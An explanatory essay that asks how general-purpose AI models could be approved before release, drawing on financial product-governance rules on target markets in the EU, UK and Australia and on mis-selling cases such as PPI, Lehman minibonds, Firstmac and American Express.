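# Pre-deployment approval of general-purpose AI models that have no defined target market

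## What product governance requires and where general-purpose models fall outside it

Pre-deployment approval is a decision, made before release, that a product may reach its users. It usually rests on an account of who will use the product and what for. AI companies now release models that almost anyone can use for almost anything. Several governments want some check on these models before release, but it is unclear what exactly a government, or the company itself, would be approving.

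The most explicit rules on approving a product for a particular group of people are in finance, where they are called product governance. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses the term for the systems firms use to "design, approve, market and manage products" throughout the products' lives. The central idea is the target market, the group of customers whose needs and circumstances the firm designed the product to fit.

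Regulators had earlier concentrated on the point of sale, but a customer can read every warning and still buy a product that should not have been designed for people like her. In 2011 the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), said that besides advertisements, disclosure documents and advice, it should look at how firms design products, bring them to market and manage them afterwards.

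### The six steps

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/2358* (2017), which covers insurance, contains the whole routine in a few pages. Suppose an insurer wants to sell a travel policy to people over 70 who go on cruises. In financial rules the firm that designs a product is its manufacturer, and the firm that sells it to customers is a distributor. The insurer, as manufacturer, has to do roughly the following:

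1. Define the customers and what they need the policy for, in enough detail to tell who belongs to the group. The insurer may also name people whom the policy does not fit (a negative target market), such as travellers with an illness that the policy excludes.
2. Test the policy against those needs. What does it pay if a passenger has a stroke three days from port?
3. Approve the policy or hold it back. If the tests show that it does not meet the group's needs, the insurer may not sell it.
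4. Distribute it through sellers who reach that group, and tell them whom the policy is for, what it costs and where the risks lie.
5. Monitor whether the policy still fits, and whether the sellers are reaching elderly cruise passengers or somebody else.
6. Correct what has gone wrong, prevent a repeat, and promptly tell sellers and customers about the remedy.

The insurer has to test again if it significantly changes the policy or if the target market changes significantly. For investments, the FCA's *PROD 3 Product governance* says corrective action may include stopping issuing the product, changing how distributors sell it, dropping a distributor or informing the regulator.

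### A group and a single customer

All of this concerns a group of customers. The distributor judges suitability for an individual at the point of sale, for example whether the policy fits Mrs Jones, who is 74 and already has travel cover through her bank. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, separates the two steps in its *Guidelines on MiFID II product governance requirements* (2023), written for the EU's main investment law. A distributor has to identify the target market before it assesses any individual client, even if it will go on to assess every client.

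The split exists because a manufacturer rarely meets the end customer and works from general knowledge of the product and of investors, while the distributor knows its own clients. Their judgements can therefore differ. A product may fit its target market but be wrong for a particular client in it. ESMA also allows an adviser to recommend a product to someone outside the target market if it suits that client's portfolio as a whole, for instance because it offsets another risk.

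Often nobody judges suitability. A brokerage platform that only carries out orders may know nothing about a customer's finances or goals, and ESMA notes that under the lightest set of rules the platform usually cannot even assess what the customer knows about investing. The target market then provides most of the customer's protection. A chat app that anyone can open with an email address is much more like that platform than like a financial adviser.

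### Who does the approving

The word "approval" covers decisions by very different people, and discussions of AI often run them together.

Firms approve most financial products themselves. Under the FCA's rules, a manufacturer must have an approval process for each investment and complete it before marketing starts. The regulator can ask for the firm's compliance reports, but no official signs off the product before launch.

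In January 2011 the UK's FSA raised the possibility of going further and approving all new retail financial products itself, though it doubted that this was practical or desirable. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarised its concerns as the huge demand on the regulator's resources, delay, cost and the likely damage to innovation. By September the FSA had rejected the idea. Read reported in *FSA says no to calls for it to pre-approve products* (2011) that Chris Pond, the FSA's head of consumer affairs, told a meeting that "we do not have the resources to do that".

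Some machinery and medical devices instead go to an outside organisation that EU law calls a notified body. A national authority designates these bodies, which are often private companies, to test, inspect and certify products against legal requirements. The manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body but can usually choose which one.

Medicines and new aircraft types need state approval. In the United States, for example, a company cannot market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Chemicals are partly subject to the same kind of control. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) describes how suppliers in the EU must register substances they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and must get special authorisation for those of high concern. Registration alone gives a government information but no veto. McKernon and colleagues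 propose that AI developers register their most advanced models before deployment, and they deliberately do not propose a licence requirement.

A firm's product committee, a notified body and a drug regulator all start from a description of what the product is for. It matters a great deal which of them can refuse approval, but moving the decision from one to another does not supply that description if it is missing.

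Outside finance, the description tends to concern the product's use more than its customer. A product's intended purpose is the use its maker states in the instructions, labels and marketing. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that the maker can expect from ordinary human behaviour. Both terms appear in *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the EU AI Act's definitions. For example, a chair is meant for sitting, but its maker can expect people to stand on it to change a light bulb. A safety rule that covered only the stated purpose would be easy to escape, because the maker could narrow that purpose by rewriting the leaflet without changing how people predictably use the product.

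### What a general-purpose model is

A general-purpose AI model performs many different tasks competently, and companies can build it into many different services. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts such a model with a specialised one that identifies faulty components on a production line.

The difference begins in training. The builders of a fault-spotting model choose the task, then train the model on examples labelled with the right answers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model instead learns by predicting missing words in very large amounts of text. To do that well, it has to build an internal representation of language, which is also useful for a wide range of tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. Another company can later adapt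 the model to its own purposes without the original developer knowing what they are.

Most people cannot use a model by itself. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. They estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

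There are four main routes from a model to those people:

- The developer's own app. The developer deals with the user directly and can see what the user asks.
- Paid programming access, through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends requests to the model, which still runs on computers that the developer controls or rents.
- A deployer's service. The deployer is a company that builds something of its own on the model, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot. The developer may see the requests without knowing anything about the shopper.
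- Downloadable weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who has them can alter the model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot watch what they do with it or take it back.

The European Commission's examples of ways to make a model available, as the law firm Freshfields lists them, also include a physical copy and a copy on the customer's own infrastructure. Under EU law, a model is on the market as soon as it is first available by any such route, even if it is inside somebody else's application, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. One model can take several of these routes and reach different people through each.

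### One model, one day

People might use the same model for three different purposes in a single day. An office worker uses the developer's app to draft an email to a supplier. A man asks the same app whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets. Somebody else uses the API to have the model search a widely used program for security flaws.

The email hardly needs testing. For the medication question, a tester would want to know how often the model gives a wrong answer and whether a layperson would notice. In the search for flaws, the model may serve its customer perfectly and still cause harm. This is useful if the customer is a security engineer, but if the customer is a thief, a better model does more damage, and the people harmed are not customers. Product governance in finance offers them little protection. The FCA requires manufacturers to consider whether a product could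 threaten the stability or orderly working of financial markets, but most of its product governance rules concern harm to the client.

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot complete the first of the six steps, because it cannot define the customers and uses in a way that shows who is outside the group. It could list office workers, patients and security engineers, but somebody will soon find another use. As Wang and colleagues argue, many eventual uses are hard or impossible to foresee, because the developer built the model without a particular one in mind.

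A model with no defined task is also harder to test. When the task is defined, testers know what to measure and which inputs to cover, and they can count how often the model matches the known answers in data they have set aside. Without a defined task, Wang and colleagues point out, testers fall back on general abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and the link between those scores and performance on real tasks is "often quite tenuous". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that new tools or instructions can change what a deployed general-purpose model is able to do, so evidence from one configuration may leave important questions open about another. For example, a good result for a model in an app may reveal little about the same model used through an API.

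At approval, an insurer must hold back a policy that does not meet the needs of its target market. A developer with no target market can neither pass nor fail that test. It also cannot choose distributors who reach the right people or notice that the product has reached the wrong ones, because if the model is for everybody, no user is outside the group. The developer can still see that people are getting hurt and respond, but it loses the early warning, because sales to the wrong customers usually show up before the losses do.

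### Could the target market be everyone?

Finance permits something close to this. The FCA accepts that an ordinary listed bond is likely to suit the mass retail market, and it asks for less detail about who should buy one. But this concession is for simple products whose risks ordinary people can understand. ESMA expects more detail for more complex products. It thinks a manufacturer may find no compatible target market for contracts for difference, which are high-risk bets on price movements. In that case, the manufacturer should not make the product available.

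Neither treatment suits a general-purpose model. Its risks are much harder to understand than a bond's, so defining its target market as "everyone" would give a tester or a distributor almost no information. A rule that kept it off the market for lack of a target market would deny it to the office worker because of the thief. The model lacks a target market because nearly everybody has some use for it, whereas a contract for difference lacks one because it suits hardly anybody.

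Starting from the intended purpose does not obviously help. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* reports that lawyers could argue either way on whether a company that allows a risky use counts as intending it.

Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should focus mainly on applications and their consequences, and in most cases should not regulate the model itself. This seems right for many deployers. A company that builds a medication checker for hospital pharmacists knows who its customers are and can complete all six steps. The approach is less useful for the developer's own app, where people use the same chat window for the email and the tablets, and even less useful for weights on a stranger's computer. Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties only when the danger is severe, plausible and attributable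 to the technology, rules on uses are impractical, and the benefits outweigh the harms. The evening search for flaws might well meet these conditions.

Anyone approving a general-purpose model before release therefore needs a substitute for the target market. It could be the developer's stated uses, the abilities found in testing, control over who gets access, or close monitoring after release. Can any of these, alone or together, give an approver a sound reason to refuse a model?

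## How a financial product is approved for a target market

In finance, a firm checks a product's possible losses, charges and sales channels against its target market. A vague target market weakens all of these checks. The EU's investment rules are a useful example because they set out each step in detail.

The main EU law is MiFID II. Article 16(3) requires a firm to approve each investment, and each significant change to one, as part of its internal organisation. Under Article 24(2), the manufacturer must take reasonable steps to get the product to its target market, and the distributor may offer or recommend it only when this is in the client's interest.

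The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2016) sets out the detailed rules, in Article 9 for manufacturers and Article 10 for distributors. ESMA's guidelines explain how to apply both articles. According to Elvinger Hoss' *Updated ESMA guidelines on MiFID II product governance requirements* (2023), the current version has applied since 3 October 2023. The guidelines are not law, but national regulators and firms must make every effort to comply with them.

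### Describing the buyers

Suppose a bank wants to sell a three-year leveraged note for €1,000. The buyer is lending money to the bank, and the repayment depends on a share index. The bank keeps €40 in charges. After three years it repays the other €960 plus or minus twice the index's percentage change, but never less than zero. If the index changes by a fraction r, the buyer gets 960 × (1 + 2r) euros:

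| Index after three years | Buyer gets back |
|---|---|
| Up 20% | €1,344 |
| Up 2.1% | about €1,000 |
| Unchanged | €960 |
| Down 20% | €576 |
| Down 50% or more | nothing |

Under Article 9, the bank must first make sure that the note's design does not harm buyers by letting the bank pass its own risk on to them. Its traders might, for example, hold a large position in the same index and want to get rid of it.

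It then describes the target market. ESMA gives five categories, and the manufacturer has to use all of them without merging any. It may add others if the five are not enough, and it may not rely on numerical scores alone. For the note, the bank might write:

| Category | Entry for the leveraged note |
|---|---|
| Type of client | Retail and professional clients |
| Knowledge and experience | Has bought structured products before; understands that the note doubles losses as well as gains, and that the bank could fail |
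| Financial situation | Can afford to lose the whole €1,000; will never owe more than that |
| Risk tolerance | Speculative |
| Objectives and needs | Wants growth over three years; needs no income and no early access to the money |

The bank also has to say whom the note does not fit. For some products, this negative target market is everyone outside the positive one. For others, there is a grey area between the two. A retired teacher who needs the €1,000 for a new boiler next winter is clearly in the negative target market. An experienced investor who has never bought a structured product might be in the grey area.

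The Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, ESMA's advisory group of market participants and consumers, worried that target market descriptions would be too detailed. It calculated that descriptions as detailed as those in ESMA's worked examples would need at least 10 to 15 levels of knowledge and experience. A bank selling its own products could manage this, but an independent distributor would struggle to match the descriptions to what it knows about its clients. Very detailed categories would also make it harder for distributors to report back. ESMA nevertheless kept its examples as a guide to the detail it expects.

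### Testing the note

Article 9 requires a scenario analysis, in which the manufacturer works out how the product could turn out badly for clients and in what circumstances. The European Commission's directive gives four examples of bad conditions, and they would affect the note roughly as follows:

- Markets deteriorate. A 20% fall in the index costs the buyer 42% of her money, and a 50% fall costs her all of it.
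- The bank gets into financial trouble. The buyer could lose money even if the index has doubled, because the note is only a claim on the bank.
- The product fails commercially. With few notes in circulation, a buyer who needs cash after a year may find nobody willing to pay a fair price.
- Demand is much higher than expected. The bank may have to buy so many of the underlying shares to cover its promises that it distorts their prices.

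The article sets no level of loss at which a product fails, but the results of the analysis can change the target market. If they show that the note is very sensitive to a bad market, ESMA expects the bank to consider a narrower group with a higher tolerance for risk. A bank can therefore approve a product that may lose everything, as long as it describes buyers who can afford the loss and want the risk. This seems reasonable, since some people do want it, but it also lets a firm approve a doubtful product by rewriting the description of its buyers. The protection then depends on whether sellers follow that description.

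Other checks are harder to avoid this way. The product must be designed around features that benefit the client, not a business model that depends on clients doing badly. Its charges must not undermine the expected return and must be clear to the target market. A buyer charged €40 breaks even if the index rises by about 2.1% over three years, but a €300 charge would raise that figure to about 21%, and the bank would struggle to justify the note.

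### Selling it and reporting back

The bank now chooses a distribution strategy. It should pick distributors whose clients resemble the target market and propose whether they sell the note with or without advice. ESMA works through a similar case, a six-year note linked to three companies' shares. The buyer can lose money if any one share falls by more than half. ESMA concludes that the best way to sell this note to retail clients is only through advisers, because an adviser can check whether the client belongs in the target market.

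Each distributor then sets its own, more concrete target market for the note. It can be stricter than the manufacturer. It can also be more lenient about the sales channel, for instance by offering some clients a product without advice when the manufacturer intended it to be sold only with advice. It can do this only after a thorough analysis, and it should tell the manufacturer.

An online broker selling the leveraged note without advice would have to do more than display a warning. ESMA suggests keeping such products away from the top of search results, or showing them only to clients who ask. Some firms block the sale if the client falls outside the target market. If the broker cannot reasonably expect the note to generally reach its target market, it should not sell it without advice.

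The stakeholder group thought that fear of liability would lead firms to restrict their product ranges so much that only private banking clients could buy riskier products. ESMA replied that national regulators had not seen this when they reviewed firms' practices in 2021. It thought the greater risk was that firms would sell complex products to the mass market.

After launch, information has to flow back to the manufacturer. Article 10 requires distributors to provide sales information. According to ESMA, this could include:

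- the sales channels used and the types of client who bought
- the proportion of sales outside the target market
- a summary of complaints
- clients' answers to questions from the manufacturer

The distributor can usually report totals instead of each sale. It can also leave out suitable sales outside the positive target market that diversified a client's portfolio or offset another risk. It must always report sales into the negative target market and tell the client about them. An adviser cannot use diversification to excuse a client's lack of the required knowledge.

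The manufacturer uses this information in its regular reviews. It must also identify in advance the market events that would change the product's risk or expected return, such as the index crossing a certain level or doubts about the issuer's solvency. ESMA sets no numerical threshold for sales outside the target market, but asks firms to react when such sales happen "too often" or become a "significant phenomenon". A distributor no longer has to review the product once it stops offering or recommending it, even if its clients still own it.

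### The package that Parliament rejected

The EU came close to changing this procedure. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) welcomed a political agreement on its Retail Investment Strategy, a package of amendments to MiFID II and related laws. The main addition to product approval was a value-for-money test. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) explains that manufacturers would have had to compare a product's costs and performance with those of similar products. A product that was much worse would have needed extra testing or changes, such as lower charges. If the firm still could not show value for money, it would have been expected not to make or sell the product.

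This would have given the approver a second standard, because our bank would have had to compare its note with other notes as well as with its description of the buyers. Rewriting that description would not have improved the comparison with other notes. But the bank would still have needed a target market, since that was one of the characteristics used to choose the peer group.

In November 2026 the European Parliament unexpectedly voted against the new investor protection rules. The vote was narrow, according to *Kleinanleger-Schutz* (Schebitz, 2026). *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) reported that members objected to both too much bureaucracy and too little protection. The existing procedure therefore remains in force. Even if Parliament had approved the rules, most of the changes would not have applied until about 2029.

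### Australia: a public document with triggers

Australia's design and distribution obligations, in Part 7.8A of the Corporations Act, have applied since October 2021. They follow the same logic as the EU rules but require more of it to be written down. Before selling to retail clients, the issuer must publish a target market determination that anyone can read for free. It describes the class of customers the product is meant for, sets conditions on how distributors may sell it, and lists the review triggers, which are events that would suggest the determination is no longer appropriate.

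The Act also requires the document to be written so that, if distributors follow the conditions, buyers are likely to belong to the target market and the product is likely to suit the objectives, finances and needs of people in that market. "Retail investors seeking growth" would be a poor description of the note's buyers, because many people who want growth cannot afford to lose everything.

The issuer sets its own triggers. For the note, the bank might choose more than ten complaints in a quarter, more than 5% of sales outside the target market, or a 30% fall in the index (these numbers are invented). Once the bank knows a trigger has occurred, it has at most ten business days to review the determination or stop selling. A distributor that learns of a significant sale outside the target market has ten business days to tell the issuer, which must then tell the regulator, the Australian Securities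 and Investments Commission (ASIC).

A public trigger makes it harder for the issuer to explain a problem away afterwards. If 8% of sales fall outside the target market, an Australian issuer that has published a limit of 5% can't dispute whether this is significant, as an EU manufacturer could. But the issuer chooses the limit, and a firm that dislikes reviews has a reason to set it high.

Issuers and distributors must also take reasonable steps to keep distribution consistent with the determination. What is reasonable depends on how likely sales to the wrong people are, how much harm those sales could cause, what the firm knows and which precautions are available. The Act does not require every buyer to belong to the target market. It treats sales that carry out personal advice differently, because the adviser already has duties to that client.

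### The UK: foreseeable harm

The FCA's PROD 3 rules are close to the EU's because the UK wrote them to implement MiFID II. In July 2023 the FCA added the Consumer Duty, which covers most retail financial services. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding causing foreseeable harm. Shoosmiths' *ESMA inching closer to a consumer duty* notes that ESMA's guidelines do not bind firms in the same way as these rules.

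Suppose the bank described the note's buyers correctly and its distributors followed the description. After a year, the bank finds from its records that a third of buyers are selling early at a heavy loss, because the app displays the index's daily movements in red and people panic. Under the Consumer Duty, the bank can't rely on the original approval. It now has evidence of a predictable harm and must address the part it can influence.

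The duty does not require a firm to protect customers from a risk inherent in the product if the firm reasonably believes that they understood and accepted it. An investor who knowingly bets on the index and loses has no complaint based on the loss alone. The duty can also apply to a manufacturer that never deals directly with the customer, if the manufacturer has a material influence on the outcome.

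The FCA has since simplified some of its rules. In December 2025, for example, it stopped requiring insurers to review each product at least every 12 months and let them set the interval according to the risk of harm. Insurers still have to define a target market.

### Products meant for nearly everyone

A basic bank account is probably the closest thing in finance to a product for everybody. MiFID II's procedure covers only financial instruments and structured deposits, whose returns depend on something like a share index. Separate guidelines from the European Banking Authority cover ordinary accounts. For investments, the ESMA guidelines quote a recital from the Commission's directive that allows relatively simple rules for certain simple products sold without advice, if they fit the needs of the mass retail market.

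ESMA's example of a mass-market product is an ordinary share in a large European carmaker. The target market includes retail and professional clients with basic knowledge and any investment horizon. Distributors can sell the share through every channel. For simple, common products like this, distributors don't have to refine the manufacturer's target market and can review the products less often, largely in response to complaints or market events.

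ESMA accepts a wide target market for the share, although its owner can lose everything she paid, because people can easily understand what a share is and can find plenty of information about the company in the press and compulsory disclosures. The target market still excludes anyone who needs full protection of their capital, has no tolerance for risk or requires a guaranteed income. A firm can therefore define its target market as "nearly everyone" only if it can name the people it leaves out.

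ASIC takes a similar approach in Regulatory Guide 274, and Australian law does cover bank accounts. A simple product can have a wide target market, but the issuer must still describe that market and meet the same legal test. A bank might write that its basic account is for people who want to receive wages and pay bills, not for people who want to earn interest on savings. The UK's Consumer Duty also applies to bank accounts, and how much detail a firm needs in its target market description depends on the product's complexity and risk.

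Some products are entirely exempt from these rules. MiFID II exempts bonds that contain no derivative other than a standard clause compensating investors for early repayment, and products that firms sell only to banks and similar institutions. Australia exempts fully paid ordinary shares. These exemptions cover standard products that buyers can research elsewhere, or buyers who can protect their own interests. Neither reason would justify exempting a new and poorly understood product sold to the public.

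A complex product will rarely qualify for the lighter treatment, although ESMA leaves firms to grade complexity themselves using criteria in MiFID II. ESMA also lets firms write one target market for a cluster of similar products, but generally not for more complex ones. A contingent convertible bond is bank debt that can turn into shares or lose its value if the bank gets into trouble, and its target market might contain only professional clients.

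A complex product can still be approved for wide distribution. ESMA's examples include a six-year deposit that pays 15% if a share index ends at or above its starting level, and otherwise returns the original sum. Buyers need to understand the index and the effect of inflation, and must be able to do without the money for six years. Yet the bank can sell it to retail clients with or without advice, and without extra restrictions on distributors. The deposit differs from the leveraged note mostly in its worst case, because a buyer who misjudges it still gets her original sum back, worth less after inflation, whereas she could lose everything she put into the note.

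ESMA's example of options is the most useful one for a product with many uses, because it gives options a different target market for each use. An option is a right to buy or sell something, here a company's shares, at a fixed price. Someone who buys an option can lose only what she paid for it, while someone who sells an option to buy shares he does not own can face unlimited losses. An investor who already owns the shares can sell the same option at much lower risk.

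The broker in the example first separates basic accounts, which cannot trade options, from advanced ones. Before buying options, a client with an advanced account has to pass a test and confirm that she fits the target market for that use. To sell them, she also has to pass a further test, sign an agreement and answer questions from the broker. The broker can do this because there are only a few kinds of order, and it can tell them apart before it carries them out.

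## What mis-selling cases revealed about target markets and suitability checks

The options broker protects its clients only if it runs its tests and acts on the results, and firms have often failed to do this. The two largest cases below predate the requirement to define a target market. In two later Australian cases, the firms had defined one and still offered products to people who were probably outside it.

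### Two scandals from before the rules

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered a borrower's loan or card repayments if they fell ill or lost their job. It suited employees with little sick pay and few savings. UK lenders also sold it to self-employed and retired people, who often could not claim for unemployment, and to people with existing illnesses that the policy did not cover.

Two or three questions about the customer's work and health would have prevented many of these sales. But lenders usually sold the policy together with the loan, when the customer was thinking about the loan, and they earned so much from it that they had little reason to ask whether the customer could ever claim. When Susan Plevin took out a policy in 2006, about 72% of her premium went to the broker and the lender as commission, and neither told her how much they were taking. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held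 that this failure to tell her made her relationship with the lender unfair.

By April 2021 firms had refunded more than £38.3 billion, according to the FCA's *PPI complaints* page. Customers had made over 32.4 million complaints, and the FCA found that firms paid redress in more than 80% of those where the customer had held a policy. Some of the refunds were for excessive commission on policies that may have suited the buyer, so the total doesn't measure bad targeting alone. The FCA's *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline Progress Report* shows that firms upheld nearly 75% of the complaints they assessed for mis-selling and nearly 66% of those they assessed for excessive commission under the Plevin ruling.

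The refunds also took a long time to pay. In 2014, when they had passed £16 billion, the FCA's *Redress for payment protection insurance (PPI) mis-sales* described the affair as entering what the regulator believed were its final stages, but more than half of the money had yet to be paid.

From 2012, UK competition rules stopped lenders selling most PPI at the same time as the loan. By then, the FSA had turned its attention to how firms design products.

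In Hong Kong, banks sold their customers notes called minibonds, which the American investment bank Lehman Brothers had arranged. Minibonds differed from ordinary bonds in that buyers received regular interest in return for taking on the risk that one of several well-known companies would default. Buyers could also lose money if the assets behind the notes fell in value or if Lehman itself failed. An experienced investor might have wanted this combination, but many buyers were ordinary depositors.

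No one was required to specify which customers the Lehman notes were meant for. Six banks told a subcommittee of the Hong Kong Legislative Council that the issuer or arranger usually decided whether to offer a Lehman product to the public or place it privately. The Securities and Futures Commission authorised the prospectus without judging whether the note was a good investment, and a separate regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, supervised the banks. The main protection was therefore the bank's own check on whether the note suited each customer, but the bank earned money only if the customer bought.

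Later monitoring would not have helped much. The Hong Kong Legislative Council subcommittee noted that the rating agencies lowered Lehman's credit rating in June and July 2008, and that Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

Banks sold about HK$20.23 billion of Lehman-related structured products, including minibonds, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council. SHINE's *HK beefs up advice after Lehman debacle* gives a lower figure, nearly HK$15.7 billion from about 43,700 people, and reports that the council's subcommittee blamed lax regulation, banking malpractice and government inaction. The Securities and Futures Commission's statement *Subcommittee Report On Lehman Brothers Minibonds And Structured Financial Products* (2012) says that agreements with banks and brokers returned about HK$8.88 billion to more than 35,000 customers.

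The Monetary Authority objected that the subcommittee had not fully considered the effect of Lehman's sudden collapse. The objection is partly fair, because even a professional who understood a minibond perfectly would have lost money, so the losses don't prove that every sale was wrong. But the complaint is that people who wanted something like a deposit were carrying the risk of an investment bank's failure. Afterwards the Monetary Authority made banks separate investment sales from ordinary banking in their branches and record the sales conversations.

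A target market might have helped in both cases, but only if somebody had checked buyers against it before the sale. An insurer describing PPI's customers would have had to state that they must be employed to be covered for losing their job. Lehman would have struggled to describe a retail buyer who understood the note.

### Two firms that had written a target market

Firstmac, an Australian lender, offered term deposits of up to two years, which the government guaranteed up to A$250,000. It also distributed a fund called High Livez, which invested mainly in bonds backed by home loans. The fund had no guarantee, and its recommended minimum investment period was three to five years. Its target market determination excluded anyone who wanted protection against losing capital or might want the money back within two years.

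The target market for the High Livez fund excluded people who wanted roughly what a term deposit provides, but Firstmac marketed the fund to its term-deposit customers. When a deposit was about to mature, Firstmac emailed the customer the fund's documents and a form with three options: start a new deposit, take the money out or invest in High Livez. In August 2022 it also posted letters about the fund to hundreds of depositors, regardless of when their deposits matured.

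The evidence in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Firstmac Limited* (2024) shows how this happened in a firm that knew the rules. Two executives and the compliance manager had considered whether depositors belonged in the target market and concluded that most probably did. For the rest, they relied on the written documents and on an investment specialist who dealt with customers.

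The specialist had no training in the new rules and never looked at the determination. She mentioned the lack of a guarantee if a caller asked about it or wanted a general description of the fund. She used to phone customers before their deposits matured, but stopped when too many were maturing. The emails went to everyone, including customers who had told her they were not interested.

Her managers wrongly believed that checks were in place. The chief financial officer thought the fund's disclosure document went only to customers who had shown interest on a call. The general manager said staff could put a prominent note on the file of a customer who needed a guarantee, but he didn't know of any such note.

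Someone who holds a term deposit may also want other investments. She might have plenty of other savings, and the target market determination allowed distributors to judge the fund against the part of her portfolio that it would occupy. The Federal Court of Australia saw a real chance that some depositors, though not necessarily all, were outside the target market, and Firstmac had no adequate system for dealing with that risk.

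Firstmac added screening questions to its telephone script in November 2022 and more in May 2023. Staff now had to reject applicants who wanted a guarantee, planned to invest for less than two years or would put more than 75% of their investable assets into the fund. They also had to reject people with a high appetite for risk, presumably because the fund was too low-risk for them.

In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Firstmac Limited (Penalty Hearing)* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia ordered Firstmac to pay A$8 million for 831 contraventions, one for each email or letter to a retail client. ASIC had asked for A$25 million. Only one recipient had invested, losing about A$185 on A$50,000, and there was no evidence that the mailing had prompted the investment.

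Firstmac is better evidence of how a check fails than of how much harm follows. The judge treated exposing customers to risk as a harm in itself. She also rejected the argument that the fund's disclosures had reduced the risk, since legislators had introduced the rules partly because disclosure did not work well enough.

American Express had plenty of data, but nobody connected it to the target market. With the department store chain David Jones, it offered two credit cards for people who wanted to buy on credit and earn reward points and store benefits. Between 80% and 90% of the cards came from applications made in store. Shoppers who applied in store could get 10% to 30% off their purchases once American Express had approved them, even conditionally. David Jones gave each store a target for applications and activated cards.

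Many customers seem to have wanted only the discount. Some did not realise they were applying for a credit card with an annual fee. If a conditionally approved customer never sent the remaining information, American Express cancelled the application after 45 days. On average, it cancelled 52% of applications in 2020. The company aimed to reduce this to 35% in 2021, but by May 2022 the monthly rate for applications made in the shops had reached 60%.

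The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v American Express Australia Limited* (2024) shows how the warning went unused. American Express and David Jones had set up a working group in 2020 to reduce cancellations. An internal questionnaire used in preparing the determinations had described cancellations as the product's Achilles heel. Under the company's own guide, the product manager had to decide whether a figure like the cancellation rate required a review. The product managers did not know who made that decision, and they did not attend the working group. The director who attended knew about review triggers but never considered whether the cancellation rate might be one.

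One of the cards did have a relevant trigger, "abnormal cancellation rates", but American Express set no number for it, and it is hard to say what rate is abnormal if half of all applications normally fail. Instead of this trigger, ASIC relied in court on the wider duty to review a determination when any circumstance reasonably suggests that it is no longer appropriate. American Express ought to have recognised such a circumstance by 11 May 2022, but it kept issuing the cards until 5 July, long after its ten business days had run out. It later paid an A$8 million penalty.

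The two sides had agreed on A$10.8 million if the court also found that American Express had breached its duty to tell David Jones to stop. The judge found no breach, because this duty applies only when a firm actually knows that a circumstance has put its determination in doubt. American Express knew the figures but had not concluded that they put its determination in doubt. This result is awkward because it leaves a firm better off under this duty if nobody considers what its figures mean.

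### The same faults in other firms

Firstmac and American Express could have been unusually careless. Several regulators have looked at larger groups of firms, though, and found similar problems.

**Some target markets were too wide.** In 2021 ESMA and 26 national regulators examined 214 firms. ESMA (2022) reported that firms generally defined a target market using the five required categories, but that some treated this as a "formalistic exercise", with too little detail and unclear terms. It was also sometimes unclear how firms used their scenario analysis to identify the target market, and there is little point in doing that analysis if it cannot change the description of the buyers.

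The FCA's *MiFID II* (2021) reviewed one fund from each of eight asset managers. Only one manager appeared to have considered whom its fund did not suit, and it could not identify such a group. The regulator also heard of a firm whose negative target market was people who wanted to invest for more than five years, although the firm accepted that some of its existing investors might stay longer. The review shows that firms find it hard to exclude anybody, but it does not show that these managers broke the product governance rules, which applied to them only as guidance.

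For ASIC's *Design and distribution obligations* (2023), the regulator reviewed investment products and issued 26 interim stop orders, which temporarily prevent a firm from offering a product. Many of the orders involved several faults:

| Fault in the determination | Stop orders | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong risk profile | 21 | A high-risk product for people with a medium tolerance for risk |
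| Wrong investment period or withdrawal needs | 18 | A product with no withdrawals before the end of its term, for people who wanted to withdraw annually |
| Target market too broad or unclear | 15 | A product with little or no income, for people seeking income |
| Missing or unsuitable sales conditions | 13 | A very narrow target market with no conditions on distributors |
| Misuse of a template | 13 | A standard limit of 25% of a portfolio, applied to a single risky asset |
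| Too large a share of the buyer's portfolio | 10 | Up to 75% of investable assets in one high-risk product |

ASIC chose this sector because it was worried about high-risk products, so the table does not show how common the faults are among all financial products. The examples still include faults that are obvious without a behavioural study, such as matching people who need income with a product that provides none.

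Templates made these mistakes easier to make. The most widely used one let issuers describe certain consumers as "potentially" in the target market. Distributors get little guidance from that word, and ASIC told issuers to avoid it. Some issuers also compared a fund with its competitors when they should have considered the buyer's needs. A share fund may preserve capital better than its benchmark and still be wrong for somebody who cannot afford a loss.

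Sales incentives can override the target market definition, as commission did in PPI. The in-store discounts and application targets at David Jones did something similar, because they rewarded applications whether or not the applicant wanted a credit card. The later reviews contain less evidence on this point. The FCA found that all eight managers had a framework for conflicts of interest, but not all of these seemed effective. ASIC's *Design and distribution obligations* (2024), a follow-up review of 19 issuers, did not specifically ask about conflicts, although one issuer said it had cancelled staff incentives to reduce pressure selling. Two issuers offered cash or gift cards for referrals. One of the two reasoned that existing clients would probably refer people like themselves, but ASIC did not accept this as sufficient on its own.

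Firstmac's executives had read an ASIC consultation paper on the weaknesses of disclosure and still relied on disclosure to warn unsuitable customers. In its 2023 review, ASIC found that some other issuers only asked customers to acknowledge that they had read the documents, while others asked them to confirm that they matched each characteristic of the target market. This left customers to do the firm's check themselves, using the same documents that the rules were supposed to stop firms relying on.

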